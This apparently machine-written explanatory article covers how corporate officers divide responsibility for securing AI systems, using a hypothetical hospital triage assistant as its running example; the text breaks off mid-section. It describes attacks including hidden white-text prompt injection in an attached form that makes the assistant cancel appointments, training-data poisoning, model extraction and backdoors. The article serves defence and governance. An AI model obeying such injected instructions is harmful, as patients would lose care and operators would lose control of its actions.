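# How chief information officers and chief security officers secure AI systems against attackers

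## The officers, the systems and the attackers

AI security means protecting artificial intelligence systems from people who try to spy on, corrupt or take control of them. Companies connect these systems to customer records, email and payment software, so an attacker who gains access to the AI may gain access to those too. Preventing this is usually the job of executives who already ran or protected the company's computers, mainly the chief information officer (CIO) and the chief information security officer (CISO). Much of the work is the same as for any software, such as controlling logins and patching servers. Some of it is new, because a model learns its behavior from data and takes instructions in ordinary language, and attackers can exploit both.

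A hypothetical hospital group with 6,000 staff has an assistant on its website that reads patients' messages and attached documents, looks up their records, rates how urgent each case is and books appointments. The assistant uses two models. The group rents a large language model (a program trained on vast amounts of text to read and write) from a supplier. It trained a smaller model, which produces the urgency rating, on old messages that its nurses had rated. Patients see the rating and a proposed appointment before they confirm.

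### The four executives

The CIO runs the organization's information technology. The *chief information officer* entry in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary lists the duties: advising the head of the organization on buying and managing technology, maintaining a plan of how all the systems fit together, and promoting their efficient design and operation. At the hospital group, people call the CIO when the assistant is down, over budget or six months late.

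The CISO leads the protection of data and systems. In US federal agencies this officer is close to being the CIO's deputy, since NIST's *chief information security officer* entry describes an official who carries out the CIO's legal duties for security. Companies tend to give CISOs more duties. The research firm IANS interviewed 662 North American CISOs, and according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISO Role Reaches “Inflexion Point” With Executive-Level Titles*, most were responsible for security monitoring, security design, logins and permissions, compliance, supplier risk and disaster recovery, among other things. Just over half said the job was no longer fully manageable. AI adds to these duties. TechTarget's *From security to trust* cites a survey of more than 400 CISOs in which 84 percent managed AI security, though only a third tested their AI by attacking it.

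A chief security officer (CSO) is responsible for all physical and digital security, including guards, door locks and firewalls, according to *Chief Security Officer* by ISACA, a professional association for people who audit and govern IT. University of San Diego's *What Is a Chief Security Officer* notes that some people use CSO and CISO interchangeably, and the *2026 Global CISO Leadership Report* (2026), the recruiting firm Hitch Partners' survey of more than 625 security leaders, counted both as the same job. When the consultancy Deloitte surveyed 662 technology leaders at organizations with revenue of $1 billion or more, only 49 percent reported having a CISO in 2026, up from 31 percent in 2023. At the other organizations, someone presumably does the work under another title.

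The newest of the four is the chief AI officer (CAIO), who is in charge of a company's use or development of AI. IDC's *The Chief AI Officer* (2026), which Microsoft sponsored, argues for clear executive ownership of AI governance and accountability for results. IBM (2026) surveyed 2,000 chief executives and found that 76 percent of their organizations had a CAIO, up from 26 percent a year earlier. The number of full-time AI executives probably didn't triple, since a company can also add the title to an existing executive's job. Other officers may also claim responsibility for AI. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *The State of AI* (2026) describes a survey of nearly 110 large companies, 90 percent of which had a chief data officer. Few companies have anyone whose whole job is AI security. Hitch Partners found a dedicated leader at 13 percent of public companies and 6 percent of private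 ones.

### Why the CIO and the CISO can disagree

Other executives judge a CIO mainly on delivery, cost and uptime (the share of time that systems are working), and judge a CISO on risk. Suppose the hospital's CIO wants the assistant live before winter, because each week of delay leaves patients waiting on the phone. The CISO wants three more weeks to test how the assistant responds to hidden instructions in an attached document. Both are doing their jobs. The assistant runs for the head of outpatient services, its "system owner", who probably sides with the CIO.

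When the CISO works for the CIO, this disagreement takes place inside one department and one budget. Business Reporter's *The CISO reporting crisis* argues that security then competes with uptime and new projects for money, and that spending can depend on the available IT budget when it should depend on the threat. *CISO Reporting Lines* (2024), from ISC2, a professional body for security staff, says that the CISO depends on the CIO's staff to install and configure the protections, so a bad report to the board can look like criticism of the CIO, who is probably more senior. The CISO may also have to govern all of a company's technology while the CIO oversees only office IT, a mismatch that a commentator in Fortune (2024) said creates "unhealthy tension."

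Even so, the arrangement is common. In the IANS survey, 64 percent of CISOs reported into IT, usually to the CIO or to the chief technology officer, who typically runs engineering. Reporting to the CIO is much more common at large companies. Hitch Partners found that 7 percent of CISOs did so at companies with fewer than 500 employees, compared with 47 percent at companies with more than 10,000.

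It is less clear how much harm comes from having the CISO report to the CIO. The ISC2 article is by someone who had reported to a finance chief, a CIO and a technology chief. Each arrangement had been fine, though the writer wondered whether that made it right. The surveys count reporting lines and the articles give the opinions of people who know the job, but neither establishes that moving the CISO out of IT makes a company harder to attack. It seems safe to say that the two officers will sometimes want different things whoever reports to whom, and that the division of work has to let somebody settle the matter. TechTarget's *6 ways to improve the CIO CISO relationship in 2026* advises CIOs to talk to the CISO about risk to the business and to resist turning every conversation to technology.

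The disagreements involve more than two people. The CISO of Main Line Health, a nonprofit health system, told TechTarget that their main worries were data leaks and poisoned data. The lawyers there look at regulation and permissions, the data scientists at accuracy, and the product staff at adoption and efficiency.

### The parts of an AI system, and the ways in

In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), an AI system includes the data, the model, the processes for training, testing and deploying the model, and the software around it, though an officer may think only of the model. The taxonomy also classifies attacks by what the attacker has to control, so an officer can go through the hospital's assistant part by part.

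**Training data.** The urgency model learned from old messages and the nurses' ratings. Anyone who can add or change examples in that data can change what the model learns. The rented language model learned largely from text that its supplier collected, much of it probably from the internet. The hospital doesn't control that text. If a published training set is a list of web addresses, attackers may be able to buy some of the expired domains on the list and put their own content there.

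A model consists of its weights, the numbers it learned in training. An attacker who gains access to them can change them to control the model's behavior or copy them to steal the model. The hospital stores the urgency model's weights in a file on its servers, while the supplier stores the language model's weights. A model can also be corrupted before the buyer receives it. Vassilev and colleagues describe hidden triggers, called backdoors, that survived further training by the buyer.

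The code that trains and runs the models uses outside software libraries, many of them open source, and an attacker may tamper with one of them.

**The model's input.** When a patient sends a message, the software combines it with the hospital's standing instructions (the "system prompt"), any attachments and the relevant records into one long text for the language model. Anyone with an account can send a message, which Vassilev and colleagues call query access. Anyone who can alter a document that the assistant will later read has what they call resource control, and doesn't need an account. Both kinds of access matter because the model receives instructions and data through the same channel and can't reliably distinguish the hospital's instructions from a sentence in a referral letter. Databases have had a similar flaw for decades, which attackers exploited by typing commands into boxes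 meant for names.

The assistant has tools for looking up records and changing bookings. A system that acts through tools like these, often without a person approving each step, is called an agent. Because the assistant has these tools, an attacker who misleads the model can get an appointment changed.

The servers, networks and staff passwords that an AI system relies on are open to the same break-ins as in any other system. Vassilev and colleagues reasonably leave these to traditional cybersecurity in their taxonomy of machine learning attacks, but the CISO still has to defend them. Some attackers are insiders who already have access. For example, a receptionist who is allowed to use the assistant for work could use it to read a neighbor's records without breaking into anything.

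### Passive and active attacks

Security specialists have long sorted attacks by whether they change the system. *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (RFC 4949; Shirey, 2007), a standard reference for internet engineers, defines an active attack as one that "attempts to alter system resources or affect their operation." In a passive attack, of which wiretapping is the classic example, the attacker only tries to learn or use what the system holds and leaves the system unchanged.

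Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks by the attacker's goal, of which they name four: to stop others from using the system (availability), make it give wrong results (integrity), get at private information (privacy), or get around the owner's restrictions on what it may produce (misuse). The table lists the main attacks under Shirey's two headings, with an example of each at the hospital group.

| Attack | Kind | What the attacker needs | Example |
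|---|---|---|---|
| Eavesdropping | Passive | A view of network traffic or stored logs | Reading patients' messages on their way to the rented language model |
| Extraction of data through queries | Passive | An account | Working out from the ratings whether one patient's message was among the training examples |
| Extraction of a model through queries | Passive | An account | Collecting thousands of ratings and training a copy of the urgency model on them |
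| Theft of weights | Passive, though the break-in before it is usually active | Access to a server or a backup | Copying the urgency model's file |
| Evasion | Active | An account | Wording a minor complaint so that the urgency model rates it as an emergency |
| Poisoning | Active | A way to add or change training examples or reference documents | Planting wrongly rated messages so that the model learns to treat chest pain as routine |
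| Prompt injection | Active | A way to put text in front of the language model | Hiding a line in a referral letter that tells the assistant to cancel an appointment |
| Denial of service | Active | An account, or many | Sending long documents until the assistant is too busy to answer patients |

Extraction is the borderline case between passive and active attacks. The attacker sends queries, perhaps thousands of them, and each one uses some computing time, whereas a wiretapper only listens. Extraction still counts as passive here because it changes neither the model nor the answers other people get. Unlike a wiretap, it leaves log entries that the CISO's staff can notice.

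Passive and active attacks are harder to tell apart when the query is itself a trick. Vassilev and colleagues report that a small set of fixed requests, such as asking a model to repeat every sentence in the conversation, recovered more than 60 percent of operators' hidden instructions for some combinations of model and data. A workable test is whether the system is answering as its operator intended. Someone who collects urgency ratings is using the website as intended, so the attack is passive. Someone who talks the assistant into printing its instructions or another patient's record is using prompt injection. That is an active attack even though the aim is only to learn something, so an attack on privacy is not always passive.

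A passive attack can still be serious. Staff can in principle recover from poisoning by going back to a clean copy of the model, but they can't undo someone's having read the patients' messages. Vassilev and colleagues cite results that extracting an exact copy of a model through queries is impossible, and that extracting even one that always behaves identically is computationally infeasible in general. An attacker can get only an approximation, but that may well be enough, because extraction is often a step toward another attack.

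### Security and safety

AI security is protection against an adversary, while AI safety is the absence of harm. Some people define the words more broadly. Shirey's definition of security also covers accidental loss, and Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025), in *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report*, include ethics, fairness and transparency in AI safety. They also complain that researchers and policymakers define the two terms inconsistently. For a hospital, the plain sense of safety, close to Shirey's "free from risk of causing harm," is more useful.

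Either can fail without the other. If a patient having a heart attack writes that it feels like indigestion, the urgency model may rate the message as routine, and the patient may die even though nobody attacked the system. If a thief copies the urgency model's file, every patient still gets the right appointment. Both fail when an attacker causes harm to patients, and both kinds of attack can lead to such harm.

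In one passive attack, someone registers as a patient and, over two months, types 5,000 invented complaints into the website, changing a word or two each time. The attacker notes each urgency rating and leaves without confirming an appointment, so no record changes and no slot is taken. Confirming the appointments would have filled the clinics' calendar, which would be denial of service. At home, the attacker trains a copy of the urgency model on the 5,000 pairs of complaint and rating, and can then test wordings on it without the hospital seeing anything. Shirey calls this an off-line attack and notes that it may prepare for a second stage. Here, the second stage would be evasion, an active attack in which someone describes a sprained ankle in words that get them seen that day, in a slot that a sicker patient needed.

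An active attack can be quicker. The attacker posts a "pre-appointment form" on a forum for heart patients. The bottom of the form contains an instruction, in white letters on a white page, to cancel the patient's next cardiology appointment and reply that everything is in order. A patient downloads the form, fills it in and attaches it to a message. The hospital's software extracts all the text, including the white letters, and puts it in the same stream as the hospital's own instructions. If the language model follows the hidden instruction, it calls the booking tool and cancels the appointment. The model may ignore the instruction, because suppliers train models to resist such attacks. But Vassilev and colleagues found in March 2025 that no existing defense gave full protection, so designers also limit what the assistant can do if an attack succeeds.

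In this kind of attack, a third party writes the instruction, and it often harms the system's own user. The attacker here never logged in to the hospital's website. The patient misses the appointment, and the log shows a cancellation from an account authorized to make it.

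## Working out what safety under attack adds to ordinary security

Security staff traditionally protect confidentiality (only the right people can read the data), integrity (nobody has changed data or software without permission) and availability (the system works when people need it). A competent security program already aims for all three for the hospital's assistant, using encryption, access controls, backups and spare servers.

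An attacker can leave all of that intact and still make the assistant dangerous. Suppose a patient with chest pain attaches a leaflet about heartburn that they found online, and the leaflet contains hidden text instructing the assistant to reassure anyone who mentions chest pain. The language model follows the instruction, and the assistant tells a patient who may be having a heart attack that the pain is probably indigestion and proposes a visit in three weeks. Nobody has read a record without permission. The model's weights, the hospital's instructions and the patient's file are unchanged, and the servers answered in two seconds.

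This could be classed as an integrity failure, as wrong results are in Vassilev and colleagues' taxonomy, but the label doesn't give the CISO's staff anything to check. They normally verify a file by comparing it with a known good copy, and no such copy exists for the reply to a message that nobody has sent before. Recognizing that the reply was wrong takes someone who knows what a safe reply to a patient with chest pain looks like, probably a nurse.

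### How much of the work is new

NIST's Cybersecurity Framework is a voluntary list of 106 outcomes for a security program to achieve, such as keeping an inventory of hardware. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, December 2025), a preliminary draft, describes what AI changes about each outcome. It has separate columns for securing an organization's own AI systems ("Secure"), using AI for defense ("Defend") and withstanding attackers who use AI ("Thwart"). The Secure column matters most for the hospital's assistant.

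Each outcome has a priority in each column. Priority 1 ("high") marks the outcomes most critical to the column's purpose, which an organization should typically address first. Priority 2 ("moderate") comes next. Priority 3 ("foundational") covers outcomes that are generally important but may be less urgent, and Megas and colleagues warn that it doesn't mean low priority. The numbers don't measure how hard an outcome is to achieve.

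Where they found nothing special about AI, they wrote "standard cybersecurity practices apply," meaning that the existing security program is sufficient for AI systems. A count of the Secure column shows how often they wrote this.

| Function | Outcomes | "Standard cybersecurity practices apply" | Priority 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | 31 | 18 | 6 |
| Identify | 21 | 10 | 6 |
| Protect | 22 | 9 | 7 |
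| Detect | 11 | 6 | 2 |
| Respond | 13 | 8 | 2 |
| Recover | 8 | 6 | 0 |
| **All** | **106** | **57** | **23** |

The count of 57 leaves out two borderline entries. In the entry on monitoring hardware and software, the phrase covers only activities that a person starts. In the entry on monitoring outside service providers, the draft expresses the same idea in other words.

The 57 include controlling who can physically reach the servers, encrypting data sent over a network, patching software, handling vulnerability reports from outsiders and telling the public how a recovery is going. A hospital that does these things well for its billing system can do them the same way for its assistant.

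The priority 1 outcomes are different. Megas and colleagues want AI systems to have their own identities and credentials, so that staff can trace an action to the system that took it. They want a data inventory that records where each dataset came from, because an unexplained change may be a sign of poisoning. Logs should include settings that ordinary software doesn't have, such as detection thresholds. Staff should learn about a model's limits and about inputs that attackers design to fool it.

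Protecting data while a system is using it is a priority 1 outcome, and AI can weaken this familiar control. A conventional database answers a precise query, so its owner can tightly control what it returns. An AI search tool retrieves whatever seems close in meaning to the question, and Megas and colleagues point out that what it shares is harder to control. At the hospital, a request for "patients like me" might bring up someone else's record unless the software checks permissions before any data reaches the model.

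The phrase appears less often as priority rises, from 47 of the 50 outcomes at priority 3 to 8 of the 33 at priority 2 and 2 of the 23 at priority 1. The two at priority 1 are managing supplier risks and protecting stored data, which matter a great deal for AI but call for much the same methods as before. Containing an incident, at priority 2, is similar. Containment matters more because incidents that an AI system starts can move faster than people can react, but the methods stay the same.

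These numbers have several limits. Megas and colleagues call their ratings subjective. They also both chose the priorities and decided where to write the phrase, and they may have given an outcome a high priority partly because AI changed it, which would produce some of the pattern automatically. The count somewhat exaggerates how much stays the same because it leaves out the draft's separate column of general notes. For example, learning from security tests gets the phrase in the Secure column, but the general note beside it recommends red teaming, in which people attack the AI with permission to find its weaknesses. The count also doesn't measure how much work each outcome takes. Publishing updates about a recovery might take an afternoon, while tracing the origin of every training message could take months.

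### The state of the guidance

The Profile is still a draft. NIST held a workshop on it in January 2026 and had more than 1,400 comments to review. Participants asked for more examples involving agents, and for guidance general enough to stay useful as the technology changes. NIST held three working sessions in April and May. It had planned to release the next version, the initial public draft, in 2026, but the project's page, NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, still lists the status as "Reviewing Comments." "SI" stands for "super intelligence," the term federal agencies are to use in place of "artificial intelligence" under an executive order of September 29, 2026.

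The Profile describes outcomes, and other documents cover the engineering. For the engineering, NIST is developing "control overlays," which adapt its general catalog of security controls, SP 800-53, to AI. NIST renamed the project from COSAiS to COSIS on October 20, 2026, because of the same order. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* lists five proposed use cases: generative models, predictive models, single agents, groups of agents, and security controls for AI developers.

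The hospital would probably need three of the overlays. Its language model is generative, its urgency model is predictive, and the assistant is an agent because it changes bookings. So far NIST lists only a concept paper for the whole project and an annotated outline of the overlay for predictive models. A CISO releasing a system this winter can use the draft Profile as a checklist, but would be unwise to write its priority numbers into a supplier's contract because NIST has said that significant changes are possible.

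### Ordinary security or a new discipline

The count is relevant to an argument a CIO and a CISO may well have when deciding whether to set up an AI security team.

One could argue that AI security is ordinary security, applied well. A thief who wants patients' records will probably try a stolen staff password before trying anything clever with the model. Many of the defenses are old too. Security staff have been restricting permissions for decades, and a hidden instruction can't make the assistant cancel an appointment if it has no permission to do so. A separate AI team might also duplicate tools and meetings while the database behind the assistant goes unpatched.

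The case for a new discipline starts with how models fail. A programmer can usually find and correct the faulty line in a program, but a model's weights have no such line. Megas and colleagues describe AI vulnerabilities as more opaque and harder to predict than those of other systems, and say that some are inherent in the model or its training data. Going back to an older version may not help, because it may be vulnerable to the same hostile input. Ways to manipulate a model are also more likely to appear first in AI journals than in the places where security staff usually look.

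The count partly supports both sides. The existing program is enough for 57 of the 106 outcomes. But 20 of the 23 most pressing outcomes come with advice specific to AI; the exceptions are supplier risk, stored data and the monitoring of outside service providers. A CISO who assumes the current program covers everything will therefore miss the work that NIST's staff would do first.

Many of those 20 apply a familiar practice to something new, for example by giving an AI system its own account, tracking its settings, or recording which version of a dataset trained it. A good security team can learn to do that quickly. On a strict reading, perhaps six require something the team may not know how to do at all: recording hostile inputs as vulnerabilities, planning for a system that acts unpredictably, judging how likely attacks such as poisoning are and how much harm they would do, controlling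 what a model reveals when it searches by meaning, watching its inputs and outputs for manipulation, and working out afterward how an attack on it succeeded. Other readers could sort the list differently, but it would be hard to reach a count anywhere near 106.

That favors keeping AI security inside the existing program and adding a few people or a contractor with the missing skills. A company that trains its own large models might reasonably decide otherwise, since it has more model weights to protect and more that can go wrong.

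However, the count can't measure how much *safety* adds, because Megas and colleagues limited the draft to cybersecurity. A hospital could achieve all 106 outcomes without deciding how long a patient with chest pain can safely wait.

### Where safety and security pull apart

Most protections serve both security and safety. For example, keeping strangers out of the training data protects both the hospital's property and its patients. But some security measures can hurt patients, and officers need to know which ones before an attack, while there is time to discuss them.

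**Shutting the system down.** Security staff usually want to turn off a system when they find that an attacker controls it. That is nearly always right for a payroll system, but turning off the hospital's assistant can delay emergency care. Suppose the CISO switches it off with 300 messages waiting, and the nurses can handle 40 an hour by phone. The last patient waits seven and a half hours. If one message in a hundred describes an emergency, three of the waiting patients need help immediately, and the staff don't know who they are.

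Designers of electric door locks face a similar choice between a lock that stays locked in a power cut, which keeps thieves out, and one that unlocks, which lets people escape a fire. The right choice depends on what is behind the door. For the assistant, a partial shutdown may be better than either extreme. Megas and colleagues suggest reducing a model's access to data, tools or networks during an incident. The hospital could turn off attachments and the booking tool but keep forwarding messages to nurses, putting those that mention certain symptoms first. A simple keyword search can sort them without the model.

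Security teams try to close a serious hole within days, since attackers may already know about it. Safety staff want to test any change before patients depend on it. Both have a strong case when the flaw is in a model. Megas and colleagues write that even a small change to a model may bring unforeseeable risks, and that making the change and testing the result may be the only way to learn its effects.

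Suppose people learn to get same-day visits by describing sprained ankles in dramatic language. The data scientists retrain the urgency model to give dramatic language less weight, and the trick stops working. But the retrained model may also underrate the urgency of a real stroke when a frightened patient describes it dramatically. If a regulator has cleared the model as a medical device, the retrained version may need clearance again, which could take far longer than the attackers will wait.

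It helps to separate fixes outside the model from changes to the model itself. Within an hour, staff can block a type of attachment or require a nurse to confirm same-day visits, and they can reverse either step just as fast. These steps also have side effects (the nurse may become a bottleneck), but people can predict them. These fixes give staff time to test the retrained model on messages nurses already rated, especially the dangerous ones.

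**Keeping detailed logs.** To find out how an attack worked, investigators want a record of every message, every document the model read and every action it took. At the hospital, such a log is a second copy of what thousands of patients have said about their bodies, and security analysts with no clinical role can read it. Megas and colleagues say that when AI tools are used in defense, logs and sensitive data should be handled in line with privacy obligations, including consent and limits on use, and the hospital's own logs raise the same problem.

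Deleting the logs early also destroys evidence of attacks. If staff erase log entries after 30 days, the log would hold only about half of the 5,000 invented complaints that the attacker types in over two months to copy the urgency model. A compromise is to keep the full text briefly, under tight access, and keep less revealing facts for longer, such as how many ratings each account requested and how many visits it booked. Those counts would expose the copying even after the complaints are deleted. They wouldn't help someone who discovers in June that a hidden instruction changed a reply in February, because the full text would be gone.

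Openness creates a smaller conflict. Users are safer when they know how a system makes decisions and when it is likely to be wrong, and the Profile lists communicating this as a priority 1 outcome. But the same explanation helps attackers. If the hospital tells patients that breathlessness raises their rating, some with sore throats will claim to be breathless. The hospital can tell patients in general terms that the assistant makes mistakes, and explain what to do in an emergency, while keeping the exact weight of each symptom private.

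### What Article 15 of the EU AI Act demands

In Europe, safety under attack is becoming a legal duty. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, broadly those that could seriously harm people's health, safety or rights. Such a system must maintain an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout its life. It must also withstand attempts by unauthorized people to alter its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its weaknesses. Because outputs are included, the duty covers attacks that change the assistant's advice without changing a file.

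Where appropriate, the protections must include measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks specific to AI. The article lists poisoning of training data, tampering with ready-made models used in training, inputs that make a model err, attacks on confidentiality and flaws in the model. It doesn't name prompt injection, but a system that obeys a hidden line in a leaflet would have trouble meeting the general requirement. Systems must also be as resilient as possible to errors and faults that no attacker caused, for example through backup or fail-safe plans. The article doesn't require systems to withstand every attack, because the protections have to suit the circumstances and the risks.

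The duties don't apply yet. National Law Review reports that an amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, took effect on July 27, 2026, days before the original deadline for many high-risk systems. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems, listed in the Act's Annex III, and August 2, 2028 for AI built into products already covered by EU safety law. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, confirms the 2027 date. Some other duties are already in force, including the duty to help staff learn about the AI they use.

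If the hospital group operated in the EU, its lawyers would have to work out which date applied to the urgency model. Annex III includes systems that triage emergency patients, but medical devices are among the products with the later date, so the hospital might have eight more months to comply. The hospital would probably count as the model's provider because it trained the model and put it into use itself, and Article 15 would then bind it directly. Some of the work can't wait for the deadline, because if nobody records now where the training messages came from and who rated them, that information may be impossible to reconstruct in 2027.

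### The tasks that safety adds at the hospital

The CISO can turn this into a list of tasks by asking, for each attack, what the assistant would do, whom it would hurt, and what the existing program leaves undone. The table gives the answers for four attacks.

| Attack | Unsafe behavior | Harm | Added task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection through an attached leaflet | The assistant reassures a patient with chest pain and proposes a visit in three weeks | A heart attack goes untreated | List the replies and actions that the assistant must never produce, whatever it reads, and test it against hostile documents |
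| Poisoning of the messages for the next training run | The urgency model rates chest pain as routine | Many patients wait too long before anyone sees a pattern | Record the source and rater of each message, and have nurses rate a sample again before each training run |
| Copying the urgency model, then evasion | The model rates minor complaints as emergencies | Sicker patients lose their slots | Compare ratings with what clinicians find at the visit, and look for accounts that collect ratings without booking |
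| Denial of service with long documents | The assistant takes hours to answer | An urgent message sits unread | Set the longest safe wait for each kind of complaint, and staff another route for patients when the assistant exceeds it |

Ordinary security already provides part of the defense in every row. Against the leaflet, a malware scanner checks attachments for harmful code, but the leaflet contains only a sentence. Ordinary security lacks a description of unsafe behavior that is precise enough to test. A tester can try a hundred different leaflets to break the rule "The assistant must never propose a visit more than a day away to an adult who reports new chest pain," while "The assistant must not give bad advice" is too vague to test. Doctors and nurses have to write most of these rules, since a security analyst can't be expected to know which symptoms are dangerous.

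For poisoning, the existing program limits who can edit the training data, but that doesn't stop an attacker who has taken over the account of a nurse with permission to rate messages. Rating a sample again can catch this, but the choice of sample matters. If an attacker has planted 50 wrong ratings among 20,000 messages and nurses check 500 at random, they have about a 70 percent chance of seeing at least one, which they may take for a colleague's honest mistake. If all 50 are among the 1,000 messages that mention chest pain, and nurses check 500 of those instead, they would expect to find about 25, which is hard to explain as honest mistakes.

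Evasion is harder to measure because ordinary patients also exaggerate their symptoms, so a single sprained ankle rated as an emergency is weak evidence of an attack. To recognize an abnormal month, the hospital needs to know how often emergency ratings turn out to be wrong in a normal one, and it has to start collecting those figures before the assistant is attacked.

A denial-of-service attack can endanger patients even when the system meets its availability target. IT departments often promise that a system will be available 99.9 percent of the time, which allows almost nine hours of failure a year. Those hours would do little harm if they were spread over the year in short interruptions, but a single outage of that length could kill someone whose message arrived at the start. The hospital therefore needs a limit on how long any one message can wait, and enough nurses on call to meet it.

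## Dividing the work between the officers

The hospital can't staff for the longest safe wait until somebody decides how long that is. The CISO knows how an attacker could delay a message, and the head of outpatient services knows how many nurses are on shift, but neither would normally set a clinical limit. If each assumes the other has asked a doctor, the assistant goes live without a limit.

The usual way to prevent this is a RACI table. Each row lists a task and who is responsible for doing it, accountable for the result, consulted beforehand and informed afterward. Several people can share the work, but only one should be accountable, since two accountable people may each wait for the other to act.

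The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, published sample divisions of responsibility for many AI security tasks. One sample, in *AI Organizational Responsibilities* (Huang and Huang, 2024), covers checking that training data is genuine. The data management team does the work, the chief data officer is accountable, the legal and compliance departments advise, and the security team is kept informed. A hospital worried about data poisoning would want to involve its security team earlier. Huang and Huang expect such changes and offer the samples for reference only. They advise listing the responsibilities first, then matching roles to them, and then teams. A company that starts from its organization chart will tend to list what its officers already do, and may leave out a new task like setting the longest safe wait.

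The accountable entry should be one person, with a deputy for nights and holidays. "IT" can't answer the phone.

Interviews with people who build models suggest that these tasks do get neglected. Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning–Industry Perspectives*, spoke to staff at 28 organizations and found that 25 lacked the right tools to secure their models. Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023) interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers for *“Security Is Not My Field, I'm a Stats Guy,”* whose title quotes one of them. The paper attributes the lack of defenses partly to missing training and motivation, and partly to company structures and goals that favored other work. Both studies are small and predate most of today's agents, and neither compared different ways of dividing the work. Still, data scientists probably won't take care of security unless an officer asks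 them to.

### Four ways to choose who leads

A RACI table assigns roles for each task, but someone still has to draw it up, notice new tasks and settle disputes. Companies give that job to the CISO, the CIO, a chief AI officer or a committee.

IANS's *The CISO's Expanding AI Mandate* (2026) argues for the CISO because security leaders combine technical depth with experience of managing risk and working across departments. IANS sells research and advice to security teams, so its customers may like this conclusion. Another advantage is that many security departments already monitor their systems around the clock, so someone is on duty if the assistant is attacked at 3 a.m.

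Putting the CISO in charge works badly for questions that aren't about security. IANS concedes that bias, regulation and transparency fall outside the CISO's usual job, and the hospital's CISO would end up deciding medical questions about chest pain. This arrangement can also make other managers careless. A Gartner document describes managers overlooking risks from suppliers because they expect the security staff to handle them.

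Gartner, a research and advisory firm, therefore recommends a narrower role for CISOs. Hollis (2025), in *FAQs Evolving Insights on AI Risk and Governance for CISOs*, advises them to lead cybersecurity governance, including the parts that concern AI. They should insist on being included wherever the company makes its wider AI decisions, but shouldn't lead that work or take sole responsibility for it.

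The argument for putting the CIO in charge is that adoption comes before security. Satyam Sinha, who ran the AI security company Acuvity, said in The Daily Upside's *CIOs Outrank CISOs as AI Security Leaders* that companies are still working out which AI they use and what their policies should be, and the CIO already handles those questions. The CIO also has the engineers who would install most of the protections. Sinha expected the security work to pass to CISOs as companies came to understand the risks. Until it does, the CIO, whom the company judges on delivery, also decides whether security problems should delay delivery. At the hospital, for example, the CIO would decide whether to grant the CISO's request for three more weeks of testing.

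A chief AI officer (CAIO) can give AI full attention, which the chief information officer and chief security officer can't. *Institutional AI Sovereignty Through Gateway Architecture* (Huijts and Suilen, 2025) describes a six-month pilot at Fontys ICT, part of a Dutch university of applied sciences, in which 300 people used many companies' models through one controlled gateway. Somebody had to decide which models to allow, for whom, at what cost and with what legal risk. Huijts and Suilen concluded that existing roles couldn't absorb this work and recommended an "AI Officer," who could be one person or a team. This is a single case with no comparison group, reported by the people who ran the platform. It may equally mean that the work needed more hours, not a new officer.

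A CAIO who must spread AI through the company has much the same conflict as the CIO, and perhaps a worse one, because the CAIO has fewer security staff to point out problems. In *Every Company Now Needs An AI Risk Officer* (Alspach, 2026), Ryan Whelan of the consultancy Accenture instead calls for one fully empowered executive whose job is to make sure that adoption doesn't outpace security and safety. This avoids the conflict as long as the company doesn't also give that officer adoption targets.

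About half of organizations also have a committee dedicated to AI governance, according to IANS. A committee can bring doctors, lawyers and data scientists together before anyone signs a contract. Technology leaders don't always think to invite them. Only 11 percent of those Deloitte surveyed named legal, compliance and risk staff as critical to their goals. But a committee that meets monthly can't stop an attack that happens between meetings, and when it makes a bad decision, every member can blame the others.

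A mixture of these approaches is probably best for the hospital. A committee can agree on policy and review the table each quarter, while individuals are responsible for the tasks. The CISO can lead on security, as Hollis suggests, without taking responsibility for the medical questions. A group of this size may not need a CAIO for two models, though it might if it had forty.

### Whether the work has moved to chief AI officers

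Huang and Huang wrote in a 2024 paper that most of the responsibilities they described might shift from the CISO to the CAIO "in the near future." By the fall of 2026, this mostly hadn't happened.

The best evidence comes from a survey by IANS and the recruiting firm Artico Search, in which 514 CISOs answered a question about who held primary accountability for AI governance (Hinton, 2026, *About One In Six Companies Say No Executive Owns AI Governance*). At companies with revenue under $1 billion, it was most often the CISO (26 percent), followed by the CIO (20 percent). At companies with revenue between $1 billion and $10 billion, the CIO led with 38 percent, and the CISO had 11 percent. A CAIO or head of AI came first only at companies with revenue of $10 billion or more, with 22 percent, compared with 18 percent for the CIO and 7 percent for the CISO.

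Only 73 CISOs worked at those largest companies, so the CAIO's lead over the CIO is about three companies. The 22 percent is also well below the 76 percent of organizations that IBM found had a CAIO. Even if the two samples differ a good deal, many CAIOs are evidently not accountable for governance.

The survey can't directly show whether responsibility for AI governance has shifted, because IANS and Artico first asked these questions in 2026. CISOs at giant companies may never have had it. The questions also covered governance as a whole, while Huang and Huang wrote about security tasks such as managing access to models and fixing vulnerabilities. The survey that TechTarget cited found that 84 percent of CISOs managed security for AI.

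Large companies seem to be creating a new job under or beside the CISO. Coker (2026) reports in *Head of AI Security Roles Surge in Large Organizations* that 65 percent of them have a head of AI security. Among companies of $10 billion or more, Hinton reports that 18 percent have a full-time head of AI security and 47 percent combine the job with another leadership role. This suggests that companies are specializing within security more than they are moving AI security out of it.

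Between 15 and 19 percent of the CISOs, depending on company size, said that no single executive was accountable for AI governance. The figure was about the same at large and small companies, so money and staff alone don't seem to solve the problem.

### Why surveys of ownership disagree

Surveys disagree about who leads AI security. Proofpoint's *The State of AI Security 2025* (2025) presents a 2025 Acuvity survey that ranked the CIO first, with 29 percent, and the CISO fourth, with 14.5 percent. Cloud Security Alliance's *Governance Maturity Is Strongest Predictor of AI Readiness and Responsible Innovation* (2025) found that security teams led AI protection at 53 percent of organizations. Fastly, a company that speeds up and protects websites, ran a survey about breaches, and its CISO reports the results in *CISO Accountability Needs an Operating Model, Not a Liability Shield* (Erwin, 2026).

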